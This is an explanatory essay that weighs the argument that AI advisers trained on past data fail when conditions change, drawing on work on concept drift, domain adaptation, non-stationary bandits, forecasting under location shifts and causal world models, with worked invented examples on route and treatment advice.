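# Can AI advisers trained on past conditions guide choices in a changing world?

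## The argument and the terms it needs

An AI adviser recommends or predicts, and a person makes the choice. A navigation app proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. A program that reads medical images estimates how likely a tumour is to be cancerous, and a doctor decides what to do. Most such systems today apply statistical patterns that machine learning has extracted from records of earlier cases and their outcomes, rather than rules written by people. The "environment" is the set of conditions that determine which choice turns out well, including other people's behaviour. The patterns work well enough while the environment stays roughly the same, but when it changes, the adviser may go on recommending what used to be right.

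Urs Gasser, who teaches public policy and technology governance at the Technical University of Munich, and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who teaches internet governance at Oxford, think this problem is deeper than it looks. They argue this in their book *Guardrails* (2024), which uses the word for the laws, norms and other constraints that steer people's decisions without settling them. They condensed the part about machines into an essay for Skeptic magazine, *Can We Trust AI to Make Decisions?* (2024).

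### From fixed rules to learning systems and back

For most of the twentieth century, programmers built AI by writing explicit rules into software. Such a system could list the rules behind any decision, but it stayed as its makers left it. Progress stalled because people find it very hard to spell out the rules behind most everyday skills. Machine learning avoided this problem by deriving the rules from data. It also seemed to make AI adaptable, since training on newer data should update the rules.

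Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger grant that this can work for a while. Their example is the autonomous driving company Waymo, which for years sent hundreds of cars onto American roads to record signs, weather and how drivers behaved. Because Waymo never stopped collecting data, its system picked up small changes in driving laws and habits. But the system could learn what works best only because different drivers did different things in similar situations, and the data included the results. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger then imagine a world where people increasingly leave such choices to machines. The machines' new data then come from choices that machines have shaped, so the data grow more uniform and eventually contain too little experimentation for the system to adjust to anything new. They call the result a "decisional monoculture", and they think it puts society back where it was with fixed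 rules.

Their reasoning separates into five premises:

1. A frozen adviser, meaning one whose rules or learned parameters stay as they were at the end of training, carries the regularities of its training period into later cases.
2. When the environment or people's goals change, its advice gets worse.
3. Updating works only if varied data from the new conditions arrive, which means records of people choosing differently in similar situations and of how each choice turned out.
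4. Reliance on the adviser removes that variety, because people who follow the same advice choose alike.
5. Machine experiments cannot restore the variety at an acceptable price.

The first two premises apply to a paper checklist as much as to a neural network. The argument's distinctive claim is that the same conclusion holds for learning systems, and this depends on the last three premises. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger support those three with illustrations and a thought experiment rather than measurements, so how far each one holds is an open empirical question.

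Premise 4 in particular is a matter of degree. The essay describes a future in which machine-shaped decisions become the *only* source of training data, which differs from a world where a fifth of drivers ignore the app. The Waymo example leaves out this possibility because a Waymo car drives itself. An adviser leaves the choice to a person, and every person who refuses the advice adds a little variety to the records. The mechanism at issue is feedback, in which advice changes people's choices and those choices become the adviser's next data. Its strength depends on how many people follow the advice and how closely.

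Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger give several reasons for premise 5. To make the data more varied, machines would sometimes have to deliberately pick options that look worse, but the reason for using machines is that they pick better ones. People would often refuse to accept that risk for later benefits. Even if they accepted it, the number of possible options is usually so large that trying them at random would take far too long, and simulating them would take enormous computing power. Human experimenters do better, on their account, because they rarely try things at random. They first imagine the outcome using what this literature calls a causal model, a representation of what produces what that lets one work out the effect of a change nobody has tried. The authors add that a machine with one such model would produce data confined by that model's limits, whereas a diverse set of people brings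 many models. The premise assumes that a machine must choose between random search and a single model, so someone who thinks machines can experiment selectively, without much time or computing power, will reject it.

The essay uses the steam engine to make a somewhat different point. Early engines consumed far more energy than they turned into motion, so a system comparing them with horses would have rejected them at once. They survived because stubborn people kept tinkering without data to justify it. The example concerns improvements that society would miss even if conditions stayed the same. The essay concedes that most tinkerers fail, so an adviser could be right about nearly every new invention and still do damage by being wrong about one.

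The political scientist Carl Öhman reaches a related conclusion by a different argument in *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*. He regards data as the compressed past and AI as that past acting on the present. Unlike Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, he is fairly optimistic that AI will innovate, citing protein structures and mathematical theorems as examples. But he worries that people would lose the capacity to begin something of their own, even if the machine's results were better by every measure of welfare. One can hold this view while rejecting all five premises, since it doesn't require the advice to be bad.

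Reviews of *Guardrails* were mostly warm, though Kirkus Reviews found it dense and academic. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson reviewed it for *Science*, and the publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes her calling it short, readable and "impressively detailed and useful". Her blog post, *Guardrails – the book, the review, and the paragraphs relating to genAI* (Bryson, 2024), is more useful for judging the argument. In it she prints passages that *Science* cut for length and points out that the book is mainly about human agency, not restraints on chatbots. In her reading of the book, a good guardrail is one that people can climb over or move, so she thinks it "a very bad thing" that companies and governments increasingly build limits that are both digital and inflexible.

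Other reviewers repeated the argument without testing it. In *Guardrails*, a review for the journal Family Medicine, the physician Franklin Berkey (2024) restates premise 4 for medical readers, writing that as machine-made decisions fill the newer data, AI learns from itself, which magnifies bias and limits innovation. He also remarks that the book offers no ultimate answer, only the expectation that solutions will be more social than technical. Fuxreiter (2024), in *Book review*, is blunter than the essay, writing that AI works well only for people content to keep things as they have always been. The five premises do not support so flat a statement. An adviser that receives varied new data can follow a changing world quite well, according to the authors' own account of Waymo.

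### Three kinds of change

"Change" in premise 2 covers three things that affect an adviser differently. A route adviser, for example, might learn from years of journeys how many minutes a stretch of road takes, given its length, speed limit, number of lanes and the hour of the day. It then adds up the minutes for each route and recommends the fastest.

Suppose first that the city opens new roads. The adviser has no records of them, but they take as long to drive as roads of the same length, width and speed limit always have. This is a *change in inputs*, in which new kinds of cases appear but each case still calls for the same choice as before. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls this "virtual drift" and defines it as a change in P(x), how often each kind of case x turns up, without a change in P(y|x), the probability of each outcome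 y given the case.

*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), a description of how Google's navigation app works, gives the example of a Californian freeway where cars typically move at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. If employers in the area moved to night shifts, the best advice for the same road at the same hour could be the opposite. This is a *change in the relation*, meaning that the same case now calls for a different choice because causes or behaviour have changed. The technical name is "real drift", or concept drift, and here P(y|x) itself changes.

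In a *change in goals*, people come to want different outcomes, so advice that achieves the old goal no longer serves them. The traveller used to want speed and now wants quiet. The adviser's predictions may all still be correct, but its recommendation is wrong. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger say that goals, as well as circumstances, must stay the same if past experience is to guide present decisions. The two technical terms don't cover this case because both describe how data are distributed. Someone who monitored the adviser's errors in travel time would not detect the problem.

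In practice, a change in inputs is not always easy to separate from a change in the relation. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) notes that when the mix of inputs changes, the relation commonly changes too. For example, a new bypass draws cars off the old high street, which is then no longer slow at eight in the morning. The classification also depends on how one describes a case. The bypass adds a new case if the case is "a two-lane road at eight o'clock", but changes the right answer for an existing one if the case is "from home to the station". Even a change in inputs alone can make the advice worse, because it gives more weight to cases that were rare in the adviser's training data and that it handles poorly.

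Not all variation over time counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term for unforeseeable changes in whatever generates the data, and excludes the alternation of summer and winter because it is part of the pattern. A full year of training records, for example, already includes holiday traffic. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes abrupt change from gradual change, in which cases from the old and new conditions arrive mixed together for a time. The survey also describes the connection between real drift and a model's losses as rather vague and heavily dependent on the type of model and the set-up.

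That last observation matters for premise 2. If a shift in habits makes every route ten minutes slower, the adviser's predictions are all wrong, but its ranking of the routes is still right, so the driver loses nothing by following its advice. A change in the environment makes the advice worse only when it alters which option is best or makes the adviser misjudge which is best.

### Three ways of updating

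A self-updating adviser takes in new information through retraining, retrieval or exploration. These methods depend on different conditions in the world.

*Retraining* means fitting the model again on newer records. Google had to do something similar in 2020, when lockdowns cut worldwide traffic by as much as half. According to Lau, the company changed its models to prioritize traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks and give less weight to everything earlier. This approach suits a change in the relation, provided enough journeys take place under the new conditions. However, a few weeks of records contain less information than thirteen years of them, and may not include a rare event at all.

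*Retrieval* means looking up current information when the traveller asks, without changing the model. The app reads live speeds, local governments' closure reports, and drivers' reports of a disabled vehicle in the lane. This works within minutes, but only for facts someone has recorded. It can also supply the map of a newly opened road, which the old model may then evaluate correctly.

*Exploration* means deliberately trying options that do not look best now, to learn whether they have become better. The adviser might send one driver in a hundred down a road that was slow last year. Only that driver's trip shows whether the road has improved, and the driver may arrive late. Premise 5 concerns this drawback of exploration.

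None of the three detects by itself that the traveller now prefers quiet. The adviser would need to ask, or to detect that people keep refusing the fast route, and it would also need some record of noise.

The example also makes premise 4 more precise. When everyone follows the adviser, it still receives data from the recommended road and can detect a slowdown there at once. But it stops receiving data from the other roads, one of which may have improved. Google explains in its developer pages that estimates for roads with few live signals rely more heavily on historical data. So if an adviser steered nearly everybody away from a road, its estimate for that road could come to depend on older and older journeys. Residents, delivery vans and drivers who distrust the app would still use the road, though, and even a few of them might be enough to reveal a large improvement. Premise 4 therefore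 requires the variety in people's choices to become too small to learn from, not just to shrink.

### Getting worse and no longer helping

Premise 2 is that advice gets worse after a change. The claim that people would then be better off without the adviser needs separate evidence, because people learned from the past too. The right comparison is with the unaided choice, meaning what the same person would have chosen without the adviser.

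In an invented example, the adviser picks the better route on 90% of journeys before traffic habits shift, and a driver alone would pick it on 75%. After the shift, the adviser picks it on 70% and the driver alone on 60%.

| | Adviser correct | Same person unaided | Adviser's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| After the change | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The adviser's accuracy has fallen by 20 points and the driver's by 15, but the advice still helps. A driver who followed it on every journey would get ten more journeys in a hundred right than one who switched it off. If the driver had noticed the roadworks and slipped only to 72%, the adviser, still at 70%, would have become a slight hindrance. A study that reports only the adviser's decline, however steep, can't show whether the advice still helps.

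Berkey recounts a case from the book in which a machine's instruction was better than a person's. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Germany after their crews received conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and the automatic collision warning system. The decision to follow the controller was fatal. One accident can't settle a policy, and Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger still argue against accepting machine decisions blindly.

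Long use of an adviser makes the unaided choice harder to define. DeNoma (2024), in *Guardrails*, a review for Shelf Awareness, quotes the book's warning that letting technology do the work could lead people to "shed resilience and the capacity to adapt". Suppose the driver's 60% is partly the result of ten years of not looking at the road signs, and would otherwise have been 72%. Switching the app off today would still make that driver worse off. Never having had it would have left the driver slightly better off after the change, but with ten years of poorer routes before it. Both comparisons are valid, but the first addresses whether to keep following the advice, and the second whether to have come to rely on it.

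Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied decision-makers such as employers who all screen applicants with the same algorithm. They proved that the overall quality of the decisions can fall, even without an unexpected shock, when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one employer using it alone. Their monoculture is many parties sharing one algorithm at one moment, whereas Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger are concerned with data that narrow over the years. The result still shows that advice can help each person who uses it alone without helping everyone when all of them use it. Uniformity is not always harmful, however. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the most prominent objection, that a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, and finds that considerations about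 people's agency point in both directions. Those objections concern fairness to the people being judged, so doubts about them do not affect premise 4.

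## What theory says about learning in a changing world

The first three premises are that a frozen adviser keeps the regularities it learned, that its advice gets worse after a change, and that updating it takes varied new data. These premises concern anything that learns from records, so statisticians, economists and computer scientists have been able to study them with proofs. Most of these proofs compare the learner with a perfect decision-maker, so comparing it with someone choosing without an adviser takes an extra step.

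### A ceiling on error in a new environment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a rule learned in one environment will still work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to serve a new user. For tasks with two possible answers, they proved that for any rule h

error of h in the new environment ≤ error of h in the old one + ½d + λ

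where d is a distance between the two sets of inputs and λ is the error of the best single rule for both environments. The error in the old environment is the easy part, since a developer can measure it on records held back from training.

The distance d depends only on the cases, not on how they turn out. Any two rules that the learning method could produce disagree on some fraction of the old cases and some fraction of the new ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of rules. A developer can estimate it by mixing old and new cases and training a program to tell them apart. If the program fails, the distance is small. The estimate depends on which rules the method allows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates this with two sets of cases that a straight boundary cannot separate but a curved one separates fairly well.

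λ is the lowest total any single rule can achieve when its error in the old environment is added to its error in the new one. Suppose that every case has one right answer, that the mix of cases stays the same, and that the right answer flips for a fifth of them. A rule gives one answer per case, so it gets each flipped case wrong either before the change or after it. Every rule's total is therefore at least 0.2. If all the answers flip, λ is 1 and the ceiling is useless.

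The proof compares h with the best joint rule. In the new environment, h can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than in the old environment, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding the joint rule's error rate in the new environment, both rules' error rates in the old one, and ½d gives the bound.

A change in inputs increases d, and a change in the relation increases λ. Only d can be estimated in advance. Two cities might have the same roads, traffic sensors and requests from drivers, while the faster route has switched in only one of them. Without journey times, the two cities' records are identical, so no calculation on them can show which city has the high λ. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes λ as "non-estimable" without outcomes from the new environment.

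The bound supports premise 2 less than it may seem to. It limits how large the error can be, but the actual error may stay the same or even fall, for instance if the new cases are easier. Still, nobody can guarantee that the advice will remain good if they know only the old records and what the new cases look like.

This partly confirms premise 3, because outcomes from the new environment are indispensable for checking the advice. But even a few of them may help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues also studied a learner that gives weight α to errors on new records and 1 − α to errors on old ones. The change can then distort its measure of error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). Putting more weight on the new records lowers this limit but makes the learner depend more on a small, noisy sample. In their tests on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights did better than using only old records,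 only new records, or all records equally. So an adviser doesn't have to discard its old records or wait until the new ones are as plentiful.

### The cost of following gradual change

Now suppose the relation drifts slowly and the adviser keeps updating its estimate of how often the coast road is faster than the motorway. For each journey, it receives the times on both roads and scores the journey 1 if the coast road was faster and 0 if not. Its estimate is the average of the last n scores.

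This estimate has two sources of error. If individual scores have a spread (standard deviation) of s, chance alone makes an average of n of them miss by about s/√n. The scores are also out of date. On average they are about n/2 journeys old, so if the true share moves by d per journey (d now stands for drift), the average lags behind by about dn/2. Together,

error ≈ s/√n + dn/2

Adding a journey to the window reduces the noise and increases the lag. The total error is smallest when these two effects cancel, which means s/(2n^(3/2)) = d/2, or n = (s/d)^(2/3). The error is then 1.5 × s^(2/3) × d^(1/3). For a yes-or-no outcome near even odds, s is 0.5.

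| Drift per journey | Best n | Noise | Lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 63 | 0.06 | 0.03 | about 0.09 |
| 0.01 | about 14 | 0.13 | 0.07 | about 0.20 |

Statisticians would usually square the two errors before adding them. In the slow case this gives a window of 79 journeys and an error of 0.07, but the powers in the formulas stay the same.

Even if a frozen adviser starts with a perfect estimate, it does worse than an updating one after about 95 journeys of slow drift, or about 20 of fast drift, and its error keeps growing. But no choice of window can bring the updating adviser's error below the values in the table. This minimum error rises less than proportionally with the speed of drift, roughly doubling when drift is ten times as fast.

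The floor depends on how much the share changes *per record*. If eight times as many journeys arrive in the same week, the share moves an eighth as far between journeys, and the floor halves. A busy navigation app is therefore much better placed than an adviser on a rare disease. It is also better placed than a driver who learns only from experience. If the app records 27 journeys for every one the driver makes, the driver's error is three times the app's.

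An error in the estimate matters only if it changes which road the adviser recommends. That happens mainly when the two roads are nearly equal, and then the wrong road is only slightly worse.

The same trade-off applies to whole families of rules as well as to simple averages, as Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) describe in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. They measure a family's complexity by ν, the largest number of cases that its rules could sort correctly whatever the right answers were. Training on the latest r records gives a noise error of order √(ν/r) and a drift error of order rΔ, where Δ is an upper limit on how far the environment moves per step. The best window gives a total error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), the same cube root as before. Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on this order in the worst case.

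Such formulas require the speed of drift, which nobody knows in practice. Mazzetto and Upfal designed an algorithm that does not need it. The algorithm starts with the latest record and keeps doubling the window until the data in the longer window differ from those in the shorter one by more than noise would explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what someone who knew the drift could guarantee, although the constant may be large (their proof multiplies the noise term by 21). The method assumes that independent records of the current environment keep arriving, which can fail to hold when people follow the advice and their choices become the data.

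### Learning only from the option chosen

The adviser in the averaging example learned the times on both roads, but an adviser often learns only about the road that the driver took. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who picks one slot machine at a time and sees only that machine's payout. They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the option that was best on average at that moment.

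In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) allowed average rewards to change at any time but limited the total change. The largest change in any option's average reward at each step, summed over all T steps, could not exceed a budget V. With K options and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that every strategy has a worst-case regret of at least order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). They also constructed a strategy that achieves this bound, up to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of K. When average rewards never change, some strategies have regret of order √T, which is much smaller over a long period.

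The proof divides time into batches. In each batch, one option, drawn at random, is slightly better than the others. The advantage is so small that no player can reliably identify the better option before the batch ends. Each draw is independent, so anything the player learns in one batch doesn't help in the next.

Dividing the regret by T gives an average loss per choice of order (KV/T)^(1/3). For two options and a budget of 1, leaving out the constant factor, this is about 0.13 over 1,000 choices and 0.06 over 8,000. A learner facing a fixed total amount of change therefore gets closer to perfect choices on average. If the environment keeps changing at the same rate, the budget grows in proportion to the number of choices, and the loss stays at about 0.13 however long the learner continues.

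Research on learning in changing conditions bears on premise 5, that machine experiments cannot restore variety without giving up too much. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, studied strategies that choose the option with the highest plausible reward, so an option with few recent trials may be chosen because its reward is uncertain. They combined these strategies with three ways of forgetting: starting afresh at regular intervals, using only a recent window, and gradually discounting older results. All three achieve the best possible order of worst-case regret. None of them is random search, which Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger treat as the machine's main alternative to relying on a single model.

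Their worry about the number of options has some basis, since regret doubles when there are eight times as many options. An inventor can try countless variations, so the regret could be prohibitively large. It should be smaller where options are similar, because trying one also gives information about those like it.

The lower bound applies to any strategy that relies only on past choices and their rewards, including a driver choosing a route from memory. People can avoid it only by using other information, such as a sign announcing roadworks. The theorem is therefore not evidence that unaided choice is better, though it does show that an unaided person might have an advantage when they have such information and the adviser doesn't.

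### Why sudden shifts defeat good forecasts

Gradual drift leaves a learner slightly behind, whereas a sudden shift can make it wrong by a large amount in the same direction every day. In *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, David Hendry (2017) distinguishes such sudden shifts from ordinary bad luck. With ordinary bad luck, a roulette player knows the odds but not where the ball will land, and an investor may know that prices occasionally make extreme moves but not when. In a "location shift", the average moves to a new level, and nobody knows beforehand when or how far.

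In a stable world, the forecast with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional expectation, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. It is right on average even if the forecaster lacks some relevant information. However, this average must be calculated with the probabilities of future outcomes, and forecasters have only past probabilities. The two stop matching after a location shift, a sudden change in the average level of the variable being forecast, so a forecast that was optimal before the shift becomes biased.

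Many economic models make this worse because they assume that the economy returns to a long-run average estimated from old data. When the average moves, they keep predicting a return to the old one. Hendry shows this for COMPASS, a Bank of England model whose reconstructed forecasts for the Great Recession had growth recovering while output was falling sharply. A much simpler model, which predicted American output from its own past values, failed in a similar way, so complexity alone does not explain the failure.

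Suppose a drive has taken 20 minutes on average for years, and typically varies from that average by 3 minutes. An adviser that predicts the long-run average has a typical error of 3 minutes. A crude rule that predicts today will be like yesterday has a typical error of 4.2 minutes, because it adds yesterday's chance variation to today's. Then a nearby bridge closes and the average rises to 35 minutes. The adviser's typical error rises to 15.3 minutes and stays there until the adviser updates its average. The crude rule has a large error on the first day, after which its typical error returns to 4.2 minutes.

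Hendry concludes that forecasting devices with no causal content can outperform a model that correctly described the causes in the past. Clements and Hendry (2008) make a more careful general claim in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*. Once distributions shift, one can no longer *prove* that a well-specified model will forecast better than a badly specified one, or that causally relevant variables will help more than irrelevant ones, though they may still do so in a given case. The crude rule recovers only after the shift has appeared in the data. It could not have predicted the change the day before the bridge closed, and it cannot predict the effect of closing a second bridge.

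This strongly supports premises 1 and 2 when shifts are abrupt and the adviser is frozen. If the adviser updates itself, the damage depends mostly on how long data from before the shift stay in its window. A window of 63 journeys, which suits slow drift, takes 63 journeys to clear them.

### Coping with a change before the data arrive

Hendry's forecaster doesn't know that a shift has occurred. But an adviser told immediately that the bridge has closed could in principle give good advice before anyone has driven under the new conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) worked out what such an adviser would have to know.

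Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its causes. A shift is an intervention on this network, such as fixing a variable at one value or raising all its values by the same amount. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent makes the best decision under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts, one can reconstruct, from its decisions alone, the entire part of the network that affects the outcome it is meant to optimize. If the agent falls short of the best decision by at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

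The reconstruction works by changing the proportions in a mixture of two shifts until the agent switches decisions. At the switching point the two decisions must be equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the network. The converse also holds, so anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find nearly optimal decisions under these shifts.

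One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need equivalent knowledge to perform as well, though not necessarily as an explicit diagram.

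An adviser without anything like a causal model must therefore do badly under *some* shift in this large set, but it may do well under all the shifts that actually occur. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would need only part of the causal network.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need when it has to discover the shift.
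- Its goal stays the same, which excludes changes in goals.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise there would be nothing to adapt to.
- The decision does not affect the environment.

The last assumption fits a rain forecast better than a route recommendation that thousands of drivers follow. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title includes the claim that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions affect the outcome through the environment.

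The theorem does not show how an adviser could acquire the causal model, and an adviser often cannot learn one from records. Records may show, for example, that a road is slow whenever it is full of lorries. The lorries may be slowing the traffic, or an accident on the motorway may be sending both lorries and cars onto the road. Both explanations can fit the same records, but banning lorries would make the road faster only if the first is correct.

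*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a numerical example. A medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients who have either high or normal blood pressure. It knows exactly how often each treatment succeeds, and with which blood pressure. The first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit the old records perfectly but lead to opposite recommendations for these patients.

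| | First treatment succeeds | Second treatment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Old records, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| After the new drug, under model A | 20% | 80% |
| After the new drug, under model B | 80% | 40% |

Bellot and colleagues use the example to ask what an observer can predict about an AI without knowing its internal model. The observer can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer after the change. An AI that has only the old records faces a similar problem, because either model could be the true one. More old records would not help, since the AI already knows the frequencies in the table exactly.

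What an observer can determine depends on what the records contain. An observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision when the new condition was already common in the old environment. Experiments in several environments narrow the possibilities further. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour cannot rule out any decision if the observer knows only that some variable has changed in an unspecified way. Data on the new patients help, but not always enough. In one version of the example, the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure instead of 40%. Even with this figure, Bellot and colleagues' bounds don't exclude either treatment.

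Premise 3, taken literally, is therefore too strong. An adviser with a good causal model and news of the change can adapt without any records from the new conditions. But building that model requires experiments, varied records or outside knowledge, so the variety is still needed, just earlier. In *Tutorial*, a guide to reliable machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) recommend using such knowledge in advance. They note that most remedies for shifting data need samples from the new environment, which may not exist yet. They suggest instead that developers draw a causal diagram, mark the relations likely to change, and build a model that does not depend on them. This protects against the changes someone has anticipated.

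Richens and Everitt's theorem is compatible with Hendry's finding that crude devices can beat causal models, because the two results differ in what the learner knows. If an adviser has been told about a bridge closure, a causal model lets it work out the consequences. If it hasn't been told, the model will still predict 20 minutes with high confidence, and yesterday's journey time is a better guide.

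### When simple rules do better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess. He calls this the stable-world principle. When the future may differ from the past in unforeseen ways, simple rules can do as well or better. A standard example is Google's attempt to predict flu from searches, which did worse than a rule using only the latest flu figures.

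His explanation uses a standard decomposition of prediction error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Bias is the error a method would still make with unlimited records from an unchanging environment, because its rules are too crude to fit the truth. Variance is the error that comes from learning from a limited sample, since another sample would have produced a somewhat different rule. Simple rules usually have more bias and less variance than complex ones. In a stable world, collecting more data reduces variance, so the more complex method eventually becomes more accurate. In a changing world, old records lose their value, so the useful sample stays small and the variance remains.

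Mazzetto and Upfal's formula shows how large this effect might be. A rule that draws a straight boundary using two clues has a complexity ν of 3, and one using 23 clues has a complexity of 24. The error that change adds grows with the cube root of ν, so it is about twice as large for the longer rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that even with perfect fitting the short rule would be wrong 15% of the time and the long one 10%, and that slow change adds 2 points to the first and 4 to the second. The long rule is then wrong less often, at 14% compared with 17%. If change becomes 27 times as fast, the added errors triple to 6 and 12 points, and the short rule is wrong less often, at 21% compared with 22%.

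Stability is a matter of degree, and whether a simple rule is the better choice depends on how much accuracy it gives up. Counting a model's parameters doesn't answer that question either, because size is a poor measure of variance. Very large neural networks often predict better than medium-sized ones, even when they have more parameters than training examples.

The principle fails when the added complexity captures something that stays the same as conditions change. Physics-based weather models are very complicated, but the physical laws in them will still hold in a warmer climate. The principle also fails when change follows a pattern. The rule that today's traffic will be like yesterday's goes wrong every Saturday and Monday, but a model that accounts for the day of the week can avoid those errors. The principle can also fail when a simple rule relies on the one clue that has stopped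 working, such as a road's speed limit after the road has filled with traffic.

The principle also does not imply that people should ignore advisers, because a program can apply a simple rule as easily as a person can. A driver who switches off the app benefits only if they replace it with a good rule. Someone who always takes the usual road fails to adapt to new conditions, just as an adviser trained only on past ones does.

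## What theory says when an adviser learns from choices it has shaped

According to premise 4, when people rely on an adviser, they deprive it of the varied records it needs. A small invented example shows how much harm this can do and how little variety is needed to prevent it.

Suppose an adviser recommends one of two options to many people in the same situation, one after another. Option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%, so the adviser recommends A. Then conditions change, and B succeeds 80% of the time. If everyone follows the advice, nobody tries B, and the new records show only that A still succeeds 60% of the time. The adviser can retrain on these records every night without learning of the change, and people will keep choosing an option that succeeds 20 percentage points less often than B.

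### The price of trying the other option

Now suppose the adviser recommends B to a random 2% of people. Before the change, each of them gives up 0.1 successes on average, or 0.002 per decision across everyone.

After the change, about 30 trials of B are enough to reveal the difference. If the adviser switches to B when at least 22 of 30 trials succeed, it will detect the rise 87% of the time. If B is still at 50%, it will switch by mistake less than 1% of the time. When 2% of people get B, collecting 30 trials takes about 1,500 decisions. During that time, the other 98% lose an average of 0.2 successes each, or about 294 in total.

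The table compares this with unaided choice, assuming that a fifth of people would choose B out of habit and that nobody's habits change.

| Successes per decision | Before the change | Just after | After 30 trials of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser always recommends A | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Adviser recommends B to 2% | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.796 |
| Unaided choice | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

The adviser that never explores helps people before the change and harms them afterwards. The one that explores also does worse than unaided choice just after the change, but only for about 1,500 decisions. The last row may understate how well people would do, because in reality they might hear from friends that B has improved.

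Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how long conditions last. If conditions change after 100,000 decisions, an adviser that explores has lost 200 successes to exploration by then, and it loses another 294 because it takes time to detect the change. An adviser that never explores loses as many in total within about 2,500 decisions after the change.

If the adviser tries B in a share q of decisions, and N decisions pass before the change, the total loss is roughly

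0.1qN + 6/q

The 6 is 30 trials times 0.2 successes. The loss is smallest when q = √(60/N), which is about 2.4% for 100,000 decisions and 0.24% for ten million, so the adviser should explore less when change is rarer.

These sums rest on several assumptions:

- Outcomes appear at once.
- Each option works equally well for everyone.
- The change happens once and lasts.
- People who receive the recommendation to try B do so.
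- B's success rate does not depend on how often people choose it.

People who ignore the advice could supply the 30 trials without any deliberate experiment, so premise 4 causes a problem here only if nearly everyone obeys. But drivers who insist on a back road may know it unusually well, in which case their success would be weak evidence of how other drivers would do. Picking people at random to try the road avoids this problem.

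### More options, slower outcomes and graver harms

Suppose A has 1,000 alternatives, each with a 50% success rate, and one of them rises to 80%. If the adviser still explores in 2% of decisions, trying each alternative 30 times takes 1.5 million decisions, and people miss about 294,000 successes in the meantime. The 22-out-of-30 test would also wrongly select about eight of the unimproved alternatives, so the adviser would have to test those again.

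An adviser can reduce the number of trials by abandoning options that start badly. If it tries each option ten times and continues only with those that succeed at least seven times, it needs about 13,400 trials rather than 30,000, though it will drop the improved option 12% of the time. Similarity between options reduces the number even more. If the 1,000 options fall into 20 groups whose members improve together, 600 trials are enough, and collecting them takes 30,000 decisions.

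Slow outcomes cause losses that more exploration cannot prevent. If results take five years to appear and the adviser handles 10,000 decisions a year, people lose another 9,800 successes while they wait. People without an adviser would also wait five years to see how B turned out. If conditions change again within that time, the results will be out of date when they arrive.

The same number of failures may be unacceptable when each one causes grave harm. In the 100,000 decisions before the change, 2,000 people receive B, and about 200 of them fail who would have succeeded with A. That might be tolerable if failing means arriving ten minutes late, but no hospital would allow it if failing means dying. A more cautious adviser would wait for some reason to suspect that B has improved, such as a new version of the treatment, before arranging 30 trials. If the suspicion is wrong, about three people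 fail in those trials who would have succeeded with A. Clinical trials work roughly like this, with the patients' consent and rules for stopping early. The cautious adviser does need a reason for suspicion that comes from outside its own records.

So premise 5, that machine experiments cannot restore variety without unacceptable losses, is false for a route app choosing among a few similar roads but plausible for a treatment whose effects take years to appear.

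### Does machine learning experiment?

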